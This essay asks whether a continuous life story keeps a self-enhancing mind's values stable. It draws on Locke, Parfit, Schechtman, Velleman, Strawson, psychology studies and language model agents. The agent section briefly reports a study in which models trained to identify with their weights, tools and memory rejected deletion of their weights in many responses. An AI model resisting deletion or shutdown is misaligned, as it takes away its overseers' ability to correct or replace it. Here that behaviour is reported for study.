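# Does Autobiographical Continuity Keep Values Stable in Minds That Enhance Themselves?

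## What would it mean for a life story to keep a mind's values stable?

Autobiographical continuity is a mind's unbroken ability to remember its past, or to represent that past as its own, and to connect it to the present. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether this ability makes someone the same person from one year to the next. A related question is whether a mind that keeps this ability will also go on caring about what it used to care about. Brain injury, dementia and religious conversion raise this question for people. Radical enhancement, a gain in mental ability far beyond a mind's earlier range, would make the question more pressing.

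Suppose a mind that cares most about the people of one small town upgrades itself twenty times. Before each upgrade it records what it is about to change and why, and afterwards it remembers all of it, including the town, the reasons and every earlier upgrade. After the twentieth, it can recount its history without a gap. When the river floods, it may still protect the town, or it may do nothing while recalling, accurately and in detail, that it once cared about the town. Its memories of the years before the flood could be the same in either case.

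### Values and how they change

A mind's values are the things it is disposed to pursue and protect and that it endorses on reflection. Cravings and habits that the mind would gladly lose are therefore not values. Values also differ from beliefs about how to serve them. If the upgraded mind discovers that the town's old levee traps floodwater in the streets, it will stop maintaining the levee, but its values will stay the same. Because values have an order of priority, a mind can also change them without dropping any, for instance by moving the town from first place to ninth.

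A mind's stated values, the ones it reports, often match poorly with its operative values, the ones that guide its choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured both in people and in language models. The people filled in a standard questionnaire, rating how much they identified with people described in short portraits, and then chose among four courses of action in each of about a hundred everyday dilemmas. Each option served a different one of the ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed as near-universal. The correlation between questionnaire and choices was 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks, and averaged 0.32 for ten language models. Even a correlation of 0.41 means that one measure accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other.

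Some of that gap is noise, since the people repeated their own answer to a duplicated dilemma only 69% of the time. Picking an option on a screen is also different from acting. But the models' questionnaire scores changed more with the wording of the prompt than their choices did, which makes self-report the less reliable measure. Explicit reasoning doesn't close the gap either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes 4,941 scenarios in which models stated values, reasoned about them and then wrote dialogue that consistently departed from those values. So if the upgraded mind says it still loves the town, that is weak evidence, and what it does in the flood is better evidence.

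A mind's values are stable if its operative values stay the same or change only in ways that the earlier mind would endorse. Value drift is gradual change that the earlier mind did not choose and would not endorse, as when each upgrade makes the mind care a little less about the town. A sudden replacement of values does the same damage in one step. An endorsed change may look just as large from outside. For example, the mind might come to care about the neighbouring towns as well, and its first version would have endorsed this had it known.

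Each version of a mind could approve of the next version's values, accepting a small loss each time, and the twentieth could still end up with values that the first would have fought. The original mind therefore has to be the judge. It also needs information, or it would reject good changes out of ignorance. But if the later mind can argue with it indefinitely, using far greater powers of persuasion, the original mind's approval means little. On a reasonable reading, endorsement is the approval the original mind would give if it learned the relevant facts and its values were left alone, though it is unclear where informing ends and persuading begins when one mind is so much cleverer than the other.

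### What goes into a life story

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory from semantic self-knowledge, though people usually call both "memory". Klein (2012), in *The sense of diachronic personal identity*, describes episodic memory as re-experiencing a particular event with the awareness that it happened to oneself. Semantic self-knowledge is general knowledge of facts ("I was born in New York") and traits ("I am usually stubborn") about oneself, which a person can hold without recalling how they learned it.

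Brain injury can take away a person's ability to recall their life but spare their knowledge of their own personality. Klein's patient D.B., a 79-year-old man, could not recall anything he had ever done or experienced after a cardiac arrest deprived his brain of oxygen. He could still rate his own personality traits, and his ratings were consistent across two sessions and agreed with his daughter's view of him. Another patient, R.B., could recall events from his life after a head injury but did not feel that the memories belonged to him. Autobiographical continuity requires a connection between the past and the present self as well as recall, and R.B.'s memories lacked that connection.

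A self-narrative, or life story, is a mind's account to itself of who it has been, who it is and where it is going. It arranges episodes and semantic self-knowledge. Philosophers often use the term "narrative identity" here. *Personal Identity Theory*, a bioethics chapter on the subject, takes that term to cover a person's implicit autobiography, most central values and identifications with particular people and roles. That usage suits someone in a mid-life crisis asking "Who am I?", but it doesn't work for asking whether a story keeps values stable. If the story includes central values by definition, then a mind that loses its values has lost part of its story, and no observation could find the story intact and the values gone. To keep the question open, "story" has to mean only the account, which may mention the town on every page whether or not the mind still acts for the town.

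### Locke's memory view and Parfit's repair

John Locke gave the oldest version of the idea that memory holds a person together. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he held that a person's identity reaches as far as consciousness can be "extended backwards to any past action or thought", and readers have usually taken this to mean memory. In his best-known illustration, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's thoughts along. The person in the cobbler's body is now the prince, because he has the prince's consciousness. Locke cared about accountability, and called "person" a forensic term, a word for whoever can answer for an action. His criterion doesn't separately require that a person's values stay the same, so the mind after its twentieth upgrade is still the one that began,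 whatever it does about the flood.

Thomas Reid found a contradiction in Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person over time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Personal Identity and Ethics*, 2005), a boy of ten steals apples. At forty, as an officer, he remembers the theft. At eighty, as a general, he remembers being the officer but has forgotten the apples. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the view also implies that the general is not the boy, because he doesn't remember the theft.

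Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) repaired the view with two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct mental links between two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, or an intention and the later act that carries it out. It comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when, over any day, the number of links is at least half the number that hold in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general has few direct links to the boy but is continuous with him through the officer, which removes the contradiction. Parfit also widened the list of links beyond memory to include beliefs, desires, goals and character traits. According to Shoemaker and Tobia's *Personal Identity*, the resulting view is that an earlier and a later person are the same just in case one is uniquely psychologically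 continuous with the other. The continuity must be unique because two copies of a person cannot both be that one person.

Values now count for something, but a mind can still lose nearly all of them along the chain. Suppose each upgrade preserves all of the mind's memories and 90% of the values it holds at that moment, and that lost values never return. After *n* upgrades, the share of original values that survives is 0.9 to the power *n*, or about 12% after twenty. Each step easily clears a threshold of half, so continuity between the first mind and the last is unbroken, even though connectedness in values has almost vanished. Parfit's count also pools every kind of link, so a mind with perfect recall might keep a high total with none of its original values.

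### Three claims about the story

People who say that a life story holds a mind together may mean three things. The constitutive claim is that the story makes the later mind the same mind as the earlier one. The causal claim is that having the story causes values to last. The evidential claim is that an intact story gives good reason to believe the values have lasted.

Philosophers of personal identity have long drawn part of this distinction. Noonan (1989), in *Personal Identity*, separates a constitutive criterion, which states what identity over time consists in, from an evidential one, which states what could count as evidence for it. Joseph Butler made the same point against Locke in the eighteenth century, arguing that memory can show people that they did something but cannot make them the ones who did it. Scholars disagree about which sort of criterion Locke meant to offer. Lex Newman,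 quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads him as describing when people judge themselves to be the same, while others read him as describing when they are the same. The causal claim, by contrast, concerns what happens to a mind, so no definition of "same mind" can settle it.

Each claim can hold without the others. If the accidents that destroy values nearly always destroy memory too, an intact story would be a good sign of intact values even if it had done nothing to protect them. The story might also help protect values while minds tend to revise their stories to fit whatever they have come to want. In that case the causal claim would be true, but an orderly story would still be poor evidence. Someone could also fully accept the constitutive claim and conclude only that the mind ignoring the flood is the same mind that used to care.

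Narrative theories of the self propose ways a life story might influence a mind, and some philosophers reply that a large enough enhancement would break the memory on which any story depends. Testing the causal claim requires applying the same change to a mind with its story and to the same mind without it. For example, a hundred copies of the upgraded mind could keep their history and another hundred could lose it before all of them go through an identical upgrade. If 80 of the first group and 79 of the second still protect the town, the story made almost no difference, even though the first group's result alone would look like strong support for it. The upgrade also has to be disruptive enough to shift some values, because a harmless one would leave both groups unchanged.

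Erasing a mind's history usually erases its knowledge of its own values too, so a careful experiment would also include copies that keep a bare list of values ("protect the town") but no history. If their values stay as stable as those of the copies with a full history, the list explains the stability. The experimenter should also score choices rather than statements, since a mind that remembers its past can repeat its old values without still holding them.

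### The parts of a language model agent

Nobody can run this experiment on people, but something close to it is possible with a language model agent. Such an agent is a language model run with tools, stored memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. The model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and all its behaviour depends on them. Stored memory is a record that the surrounding software keeps outside the weights and feeds back to the model when it seems relevant. A persona is the character the model displays, set by its training or instructions. A self-description file is a stored text, loaded each time the agent runs, that describes who the agent is and what it values. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent, Ada, that has all of these parts. Ada runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which by itself retains nothing from one session to the next. Without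 changing the weights, outside software retrieves material from past sessions and loads the Card, a document that sets out eleven values, the ways in which each can fail, and Ada's voice and manner of reasoning.

An engineer could delete Ada's session memory and leave the Card, do the reverse, or retrain the weights and touch neither. Which of these parts holds the agent's values is less obvious. A persona may be a thin layer. When Huang and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that best fitted a named value, the models chose correctly about 89% of the time, but did somewhat worse when told to impersonate someone who held that value. An agent's view of what it is may not do much to keep its values stable either, because training can change that view. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained to identify with their weights, with a single running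 instance, or with their weights together with their tools, access and memory. Models trained to identify with this last combination rejected the deletion of their weights in 19 to 70% of responses. Four of the five models tested did so less often than when they were trained to identify with their weights alone.

### Where the cases fall

Sorting cases by whether the story survived and whether the values did gives four groups.

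| | Operative values kept | Operative values lost |
|---|---|---|
| Life story kept | Most adults over most years; the upgraded mind that still protects the town | Brain disease or injury that spares memory; some religious converts; the upgraded mind that ignores the flood |
| Life story lost | People with amnesia whose character survives; an agent that loses its stored memory but keeps its weights | Some late dementia; an agent whose developers erase its memory and retrain it toward other ends |

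Some of these placements are guesses until someone measures the values. D.B. knew his own traits, but trait ratings don't show what he would protect. Shoemaker and Tobia warn that the familiar story of Phineas Gage may be myth. In that story, friends of the railway foreman found him "no longer Gage" after an iron rod passed through his brain in 1848, which would make him a clear case of lost values. Converts are hard to place because they remember their earlier lives but may tell them in a new way, and whether that counts as keeping the story depends on how much retelling one allows.

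A single sound case of someone who kept their life story but lost their values would refute the claim that a life story guarantees stable values. A sound case of someone whose values survived the loss of their story would show that values can last without one. Neither case would refute the weaker causal claim that a life story makes values more likely to last. Counting published cases will not settle that claim, because doctors are far more likely to write up a patient whose character changed than one whose character stayed the same.

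## How could a life story hold values in place?

A life story can make values more likely to last only if having the story changes what a mind later wants or does. Few writers on life stories have tried to explain how that would happen. Most wanted to know what makes someone a person, or what distinguishes an action from a mere movement. Their theories still suggest several ways a story might hold values in place, each of which would prevent some changes in values and allow others.

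### Seeing the world through a story

The philosopher Marya Schechtman set out one of the best-known narrative theories of the self in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). On her narrative self-constitution view, people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, in which each event gets its meaning from its place in the whole. Most of this understanding stays in the background, and in the interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman describes it as a lens through which people act and experience the world. For example, when she answers the interviewer's questions, she already understands herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, doing something that may have consequences for her, and this affects what she writes.

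*Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera, 2010) describes two constraints that Schechtman places on which life stories count. Under the articulation constraint, people should be able to explain why they act, believe and feel as they do. Under the reality constraint, the story has to fit the basic facts and give way to contrary evidence. For example, someone who believes they have killed thousands of people with their thoughts does not become a murderer by believing it.

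Suppose the upgraded mind understands itself as the town's protector. A rising river then looks like an emergency that concerns it, and it couldn't easily explain doing nothing. Such a story would work against changes that make no sense to the mind, such as a whim or a spell of indifference, but would do much less against a change the mind can explain. The mind might say, "I cared about one town until I learned how many towns there are," which is clear and may be accurate. Schechtman wants a story to respect facts such as where someone was born, what work they do and whether they have children. She allows people to disagree about what the facts of a life mean, and the town's importance is that kind of question.

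People can also explain their choices fluently without knowing what caused them. Beck (2013), in *The Misunderstandings of the Self-Understanding View*, cites an experiment in which people compared identical items for quality. Most preferred certain items because of their position, but insisted that they had judged only on quality. Schechtman's own example of a man who doesn't notice his hostility to his brother raises a related problem. She treats the hostility as less a part of his identity than the things he can articulate, while Mackenzie and Poltera reply that it is central to who he is whether or not he knows about it. Their reply matters for value stability because a value that guides behavior but is missing from the story can strengthen or weaken without making the story less coherent.

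In 2001 Schechtman added a requirement she calls empathic access, which she developed in a dispute with Parfit over an imagined Russian nobleman who fears losing his youthful ideals. Beyond remembering the facts, people must still be able to feel an earlier self's outlook from the inside and sympathize with it. Such access would greatly help the upgraded mind keep its values, because if it still feels its old fear for the town when the river rises, that fear can compete with newer concerns. But Schechtman's claim is constitutive, meaning that a self needs empathic access in order to survive. It gives no reason to expect that a mind will keep the feeling, and an upgrade that dulled the fear would also remove the access.

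Schechtman's *Staying Alive* (2014) gives a person's own storytelling a smaller role than her earlier theory did. It distinguishes the moral self, who needs a self-narrative to answer for past actions, from the basic person, who doesn't need one. Bělohrad's *On Schechtman's Person Life View* (2014) explains that the earlier theory left out infants and adults with dementia, who cannot tell their own stories, whereas the newer one lets other people tell stories for them. In the newer theory, a person is whoever leads a "person life", a cluster of bodily and mental development, dealings with other people, and social institutions. No single part of the cluster is essential, so a person could presumably survive a complete change of values.

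The newer theory suggests that other people can also help hold values in place, because they can reject what someone says about themselves. If neighbours keep treating the mind as the town's protector, it is harder for the mind to quietly abandon that role. This pressure works only while the neighbours can notice a change and the mind still cares what they think.

### Acting out the story

Velleman's essay "The Self as Narrator", collected in *Self to Self* (2020), describes a more exact mechanism. Velleman starts with a robot that the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined. The robot rolls around producing the autobiography of a character called Gilbert, and if someone hits it with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes the blow. Dennett took Gilbert to be a fiction. Velleman points out that a robot able to fit its story to its behaviour could also fit its behaviour to its story. It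 could say "I'm going into the closet" and then go in partly because it had said so.

In Velleman's example, one routine pushes the robot toward the supply closet for new batteries, and another pushes it toward the library to fetch a book for a professor. A narrative module keeps the robot's autobiography up to date, including which routines are running and where each would send the robot. The module generates the next sentence that would make the most sense in the story so far, "I'm heading for the library." Because the robot is disposed to keep its story true, the sentence strengthens the library routine. The robot goes to the library, which makes the sentence true, and the trip becomes part of the story that the next sentence has to fit.

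Velleman thinks people do the same thing, as when someone puttering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home" to get out of the door. He cites an experiment in which people who predicted that they would vote did so at a higher rate than average. A larger replication by Smith, Gerber and Orlich, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (2003), found no effect on turnout, which weakens that evidence. Velleman also cites studies of emotion in which people acted annoyed or euphoric depending on which they had come to believe they felt. These studies all concern single acts or moods over short periods, and none followed a person's values for years.

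The loop can preserve bad habits as easily as good ones. Velleman quotes the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose 1945 book *Self-Consistency* discusses intelligent students who could not learn to spell despite long tutoring. Lecky thought such a student had come to define himself as a poor speller, and misspelled words for the same reason he refused to steal. Velleman considers this exaggerated, but he would like to believe that a drive for self-consistency is one cause among several.

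Velleman says the story only tips the balance between existing motives. If they are too unequal, announcing the weaker one changes nothing. In an invented example, a mind's pull toward protecting the town has a strength of 10, its pull toward an astronomy project has a strength of 6, and naming either one in its story adds 3 to that pull. Each upgrade takes 1 away from the pull toward the town. Without a story, the mind abandons the town after the fifth upgrade, when that pull has fallen to 5. If the mind keeps naming the town in its story, it holds out until the eighth upgrade. The story delays the change by three upgrades, but the mind's steady behaviour hides how far the original motive has weakened.

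After the eighth upgrade the story names astronomy, so astronomy now has a strength of 9 and the town 2. The pull toward the town would have to rise above 9 to win again, though 6 would once have been enough to tie. The loop therefore helps keep in place whichever values the current story contains, including new ones. The example also assumes, in the story's favor, that the module keeps naming the town for as long as it can. In Velleman's account, the module looks for the action that the agent's present motives would best explain. Once astronomy becomes the stronger motive, "I'm going back to my telescope" may be the sentence that makes more sense.

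Velleman does not claim that a whole life story holds values in place. He thinks people tell many small, disconnected stories about meals and phone calls, and he denies that the inner narrator makes someone the same person over time. His mechanism needs only a current self-description, such as "I am the one who protects the town". A mind that had forgotten every flood could still have that description, so the mechanism supports the claim that semantic self-knowledge keeps values stable at least as well as it supports the same claim about autobiographical continuity.

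### Keeping a promise and keeping a plan

In *Oneself as Another* (1990), the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur distinguished a person's character, the lasting dispositions by which others recognise them, from the constancy they show in keeping their word. Character can change without anyone deciding that it should, but a person can hold firm to a promise even after their wishes have changed. Ricoeur thought narrative connects the two because it shows how a character came about and who has to answer for the promise.

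Ricoeur's idea applies well to the upgraded mind because it concerns commitments that remain after desire has gone. A mind that promised to protect the town might do so in the flood without any feeling for the place. The town would benefit, but only because the mind still valued keeping promises. The mind would do what it promised and perhaps nothing more, and an upgrade that weakened its respect for promises would remove the town's protection along with all its other commitments.

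Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, gives plans the role that Ricoeur gives promises. People adopt plans ("I'll repair the levee in spring") and policies ("I always answer flood warnings") and don't normally reconsider them, rather than deciding afresh at every moment what to do. In *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality*, Altshuler quotes Bratman's view that human agents reflect on their motives, organise their activity through plans and policies, and see themselves as lasting through time, and describes Peter Goldie's argument that stories help people do all three. Altshuler gives the example of remembering how he tried to jump a fence after a night out and ripped his favourite jeans. The memory embarrasses him, so he imagines walking around the fence next time and finds that satisfying to picture. Goldie thought that repeating such rehearsals could build character until some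 actions became unthinkable.

A puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows a limit on how far plans can guide action. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following noon. The toxin causes severe nausea but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning whether or not the person drinks, so by noon there will be no reason to drink, and anyone who knows this seems unable to form the intention. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, explains how Bratman separates this case from ordinary temptation. Dieters expect that they would regret giving in to dessert and would not regret holding out, whereas people facing the toxin expect to regret following their plan and not to regret abandoning it. Bratman's distinction rests on how people expect to see the matter at "plan's end", the point after which their attitude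 to the action will no longer change.

On Bratman's account, a plan can hold an agent to its course if the agent expects that, at plan's end, it would regret having given up. Suppose a mind plans to protect a town from floods, and an upgrade leaves it fascinated by astronomy for a week. It can expect to regret ignoring a flood once the fascination passes, so the plan can carry it through. But if the upgrade changes its values for good, the mind will later be glad that it dropped the town, and Bratman's condition fails. As in the toxin puzzle, a mind that foresaw such an upgrade might not even be able to sincerely intend to protect the town afterwards.

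Hinchman thinks that Bratman gets the details wrong and that narrative can correct them. On his account, someone who forms an intention is telling a story to a later self who will look back on the action, and the self who has to act is a character in that story. A dieter at the dessert tray may find the story absurd then, but can still go along with it by looking ahead to how things will seem at the end. Narrative can therefore help people keep their intentions, but the story will not persuade a later self who has different values. Hinchman also accepts that an intention loses its authority once a person actually reconsiders and changes their mind. A large gain in intelligence would give a mind the ability and the occasion to reconsider nearly everything it had decided.

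### The stories people actually tell

Dan McAdams, an American psychologist, has studied life stories since the 1980s by asking people to tell them. He divides personality into three layers: broad traits, such as sociability; goals, motives and values; and the life story. People begin to put this story together in late adolescence and keep revising it, and it gives their lives some unity and purpose. Because McAdams's scheme places values and story in different layers, it allows one to change while the other stays the same. Testing whether the story holds values in place requires that possibility.

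In this scheme, a life story could keep a goal stable by giving a person several reasons to hold it. A teacher might explain her work by pointing to a kind adult in her childhood, a bad year she survived and a future in which her pupils do well. If she gave up teaching, she would have to reinterpret each of these, which would discourage her from drifting away out of boredom. The story would do little to prevent a conversion or a disillusionment, because both are familiar turning points in life stories and would give her a ready way to explain the change.

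McAdams, Diamond and colleagues (1997), in *Stories of Commitment*, compared adults who were unusually devoted to the next generation with adults who were less so. The devoted group more often described bad events that led to something good, and more often said that they had held firm moral beliefs since their youth. If those reports were accurate, strong stories and steady values went together. But the researchers relied on adults' memories of their early beliefs, and someone whose beliefs had changed might also remember them as firm. Even accurate reports would not show whether the stories or the values came first, because people with steady values can more easily tell a steady story.

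People often choose different scenes when they retell their life stories. In *Continuity and Change in the Life Story*, McAdams, Bauer and colleagues (2006) asked students to describe ten key scenes from their lives, then asked again three months and three years later. Most of the original scenes did not reappear, but the complexity and emotional tone of the accounts were much steadier. If a value depended on particular remembered scenes, it would have been at risk within months, so lasting values probably depend on something more general.

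### People without a life story

In *Against Narrativity*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that people ordinarily experience their lives as stories and the claim that they need to do so to live well. He distinguishes between Diachronic and Episodic people. Diachronic people naturally feel that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. Episodic people have little or no such feeling, though they know they are the same human being throughout. Strawson considers himself Episodic. He can remember falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up toward him, but has no sense that this happened to the self he is now.

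Episodic people can have good memories. Strawson's example is the novelist John Updike, who had a powerful memory and a highly consistent character, yet described a persistent sensation of just beginning. To explain this, Strawson compares ethical development to musical practice, which shapes how a musician plays even if the musician recalls none of the sessions. He also quotes the Earl of Shaftesbury, who was content to become a new self every hour as long as he kept his "opinion", which Strawson takes to mean his whole outlook and moral identity. On this view, values persist as trained dispositions, and a mind could keep protecting the town without thinking about its own past.

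Strawson's evidence is thin. He relies on his own experience, his impressions of friends and family, and a list of writers, and nobody measured these people's values over time. Shaftesbury's remark expresses what he wished to keep, but doesn't show that he kept it. Still, Strawson's examples make it plausible that some people hold steady values without a life story.

Mackenzie and Poltera reply with the case of Elyn Saks, a law professor who wrote a memoir of her schizophrenia. Saks describes psychosis as a series of random moments that nothing holds together. Mackenzie and Poltera take this to be what truly Episodic experience is like, and conclude that people need to integrate their experience into a story to flourish. But Strawson's Episodics are not like this. They remember their pasts, carry out plans and keep their friends, and Mackenzie and Poltera themselves point out that Strawson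 has to credit Episodics with abilities that schizophrenia can impair. Saks's psychosis shows the harm of being unable to order experience in time, which is very different from being able to order it but having no interest in making it into a story.

Saks's recovery supports the narrativists better. For years she struggled to accept her medication because she wanted to live as her authentic self and believed the drugs undermined it. To manage her illness, she had to accept it as part of who she was, and then taking the drugs no longer seemed false to her. Changing how she understood her own story appears to have helped her pursue the academic life she had wanted all along. But this is one case, told by Saks herself, and the drugs and years of therapy were also helping.

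Other replies define a life story more loosely. In 2007 Schechtman replied to Strawson that people need only recognise themselves as continuing and accept that their past affects their present rights and duties. They need not identify emotionally with their past selves. In her interview she adds that a life doesn't have to resemble a novel. Hyvärinen, in *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, recognises himself in Strawson's description of Episodic people but thinks Strawson defines narrative too narrowly. Lukić (2024) concedes that there may be very few exceptions but argues that Strawson offers no valid alternative to narrative identity.

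These replies may rescue the claim that nearly everyone has a self-narrative, but they make it less useful for explaining stable values. Strawson remarks that if making coffee counts as a narrative because it involves doing things in the right order, the claim that people live narratively is trivial. Schechtman's minimal version has a similar problem, because a mind could recognise itself as continuing and accept its old debts yet have no remaining interest in the town. Only rich stories, with goals and feelings in them, might influence values, and Strawson says he lives without those.

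### Telling the same past differently

Even someone with a rich life story is free to decide what the past meant. Later events fix the meaning of earlier ones, as in Altshuler's example of the hobbits' quest to destroy a ring, which counts as a triumph or a failure only once it is clear whether they succeed. The philosopher John Fischer says that narratives have "loops" of this kind, which let people change the significance of their past, though not the past itself. For example, Horace Pippin took up painting to strengthen an arm wounded in the First World War, and the talent he displayed gave the wound a more positive meaning. Altshuler goes further than Fischer and argues that later conduct can help settle what someone's earlier motives were. People identify their past motives by asking which ones would make sense of their actions, and how they understand those actions depends partly on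 what came of them.

This gives the mind that ignores the flood an easy way to keep its story. It can acknowledge that it guarded the town for years, then say that it learned from the town how to care about anything and that all this caring was for the sake of its present work. The mind can explain itself, and every date and deed in its account is correct, so the account satisfies both of Schechtman's constraints. Velleman's narrative module might well select this version over an admission of betrayal, since it makes better sense of the mind's current motives. The first version of the mind would still have called ignoring the flood a betrayal.

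Requiring the story to be accurate does not solve the problem. Strawson argues that some people constantly and unconsciously falsify their own pasts, a tendency he calls revision, while others hardly do it at all. A mind that hardly revises could still retell its years in the town as preparation for something greater, because that retelling contains no false statement about what happened. Asking for a better story does not help either. Kauppinen, in *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, defends the view that a life goes better when its parts connect like those of a good story, and "I outgrew my small beginnings" connects them very well.

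Schechtman's account of narrative offers a more promising reply. She says that engaging with one's life as a narrative means occupying several points of view at once, including those of one's past selves. A retelling that left out the early mind's view of the town would then be defective. But the later mind could take up that view, understand why the town mattered, and still overrule it. The early view could help keep values stable only if it had some influence over the later mind's choices, and narrative form does not guarantee that influence.

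Retelling may also fail to remove the old value. Altshuler describes an objection to narrative theories that any unified story has to leave out the parts of a person that don't fit. Velleman had raised a similar worry that when people disown some of their desires, those desires keep operating, now beyond their control. The upgraded mind might tell its new story with conviction and still go to the levee when the water rises, because it still cares about the town despite the story.

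The notes that the mind wrote before each upgrade would make a retelling easier to detect. They record what it cared about before it had any reason to reinterpret it, so an outsider could compare them with the later version. Experiments on memory suggest that people often revise their earlier opinions without noticing. But even with the notes, the mind could accept every one as genuine and still read it as the work of a younger self who did not yet understand. The notes would protect the town only if the later mind already gave some weight to what its earlier self wanted.

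## If a mind keeps its memories but changes its values, is it still the same mind?

Someone who expects their later self to reverse a decision can give another person the power to prevent it. Derek Parfit imagined such a case in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and retold it in *Reasons and Persons*. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and wants her to think of him as someone else if he loses them.

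By middle age the husband has lost his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. His memory is intact, since he still knows what she promised.

### What the wife could believe

Normally, the person who receives a promise can waive it. Parfit allows for exceptions, such as a smoker who makes a friend promise never to hand over cigarettes and then begs for one, but addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. He stipulates that the nobleman's judgement is clear. So the wife can believe that her promise still holds only if she thinks the man she made it to is, in some sense, gone. Her promise would then resemble a promise to look after the children of a friend who has since died, because nobody is left who could waive it.

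Parfit finds this belief understandable, but he doesn't say that the older man is literally a different person. Chains of memory, intention and character still link the young man to the old one, so psychological continuity holds and only connectedness has weakened. He speaks of "successive selves" within one life, as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union, and he says there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. On this view, the upgraded mind that ignores the flood is a later self of the mind that loved the town. Anyone who made a promise to the earlier self might still owe it to that self.

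The philosopher Simon Beck thinks this way of talking creates problems. In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), he argues that if a promise binds only the self who makes it, the young man had no right to sign away land that a later self would inherit. Twenty years have probably changed the wife too, which would cancel her promise. And if the husband's change of politics counts as the death of the man she married, she is a widow and her marriage vows have lapsed. Beck also makes a simpler point that doesn't require taking "selves" so literally. The middle-aged man keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole man, not only to the socialist in him, so he keeps some right to release her.

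### Schechtman's other Russians

Marya Schechtman, who argues that the stories people live by make them who they are, uses Parfit's case of the nobleman against him. *Personality and persistence* (Schechtman, 2004) distinguishes continuity of consciousness, which amnesia breaks, from continuity of personality, which the nobleman's change of values breaks. Theories of psychological continuity combine both into a single measure. Schechtman objects that the two can imply opposite conclusions about whether someone has survived, and that no single criterion can satisfy both.

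Schechtman also argues that each kind depends on the other, and supports this with variations on the story. In some, the nobleman keeps his land because he learns that his comrades are corrupt, or that the peasants would use the wealth in ways that kept them in subjection, or because he comes to see his youthful socialism as a naive response to real injustice. He still feels the force of his old ideals, but other considerations outweigh them, and Schechtman thinks he survives. In another version, amnesia makes him forget his plan, but he still cares about the common man and distrusts the owners of industry. She expects that he would feel little threat to his survival, because those attitudes are bound up with memories of his life.

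In one of her versions, the man keeps his land because he learns that giving it away would harm the peasants. This changes his beliefs but not his values, since the young socialist might have done the same had he known. The version in which he comes to find his ideals naive is harder to classify. He might reach that conclusion through honest thought or because it lets him stay rich, and in either case he could remember his youth with sympathy.

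Beck, in *Going Narrative*, replies that the Russian case doesn't show that survival requires a stable personality. It would show this only if it were absurd to say that the nobleman survives. But Parfit says only that the wife "might plausibly" feel bound, which leaves room for her to think that her husband has survived and can release her. Beck also denies that people need sympathy with an earlier self to have a rich connection to it. He cringes at what he did at sixteen, which requires him to see those actions as his own, yet he has no sympathy left for the values behind them.

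Beck's last argument is that psychological theories require a later wish to come from the earlier one, not just resemble it. He is answering Schechtman, who says that such a theory must count an amnesiac with an inexplicable wish to give money to peasants as the same man as the young Russian, who had the same wish. Because the amnesiac's wish is inexplicable, it has no such origin, so on Beck's reading the young Russian doesn't survive as the amnesiac. He does survive as the nobleman who remembers everything but has lost his central values.

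The embarrassment example is convincing, and it counts against assuming that someone who sees their past as their own still values what they valued then. Even if Beck is right that the nobleman survives, the peasants may still get nothing.

### What people judge when morals or memories go

Parfit, Schechtman and Beck all appeal to what readers will find natural to say, which psychologists have measured. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) gave 148 Americans one of five versions of a story about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after an accident. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 when the surgery left his mind unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he lost either the memories of his life or his desires. It passed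 the neutral midpoint of 4 only when he lost his moral conscience, reaching 4.8.

In a second experiment, 209 Americans imagined pills that each permanently altered one trait, and rated how much each pill would make the taker a different person. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked a similar question about people's own futures. About 90 of their 292 participants imagined unspecified changes in themselves and rated each from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). In both studies, participants judged that changes to morality would alter a person's identity the most, and changes to memories much less.

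| What changes | Strohminger and Nichols: another person | Molouki and Bartels: oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 48 |
| Desires or preferences | 40 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 26 |

Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the 2014 study in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

Values include more than morality, however. Jim lost his conscience altogether, whereas a mind that drops the town for astronomy might stay honest and kind. Its change is closer to Jim's loss of his desires, which changed him no more than amnesia did. The nobleman's socialism was also a controversial moral belief, and Heiphetz (2018) describes evidence that people expect less change in someone who gives up a controversial moral belief, such as one about abortion, than in someone who gives up a widely shared one, such as one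 about murder.

### The relatives of 248 patients

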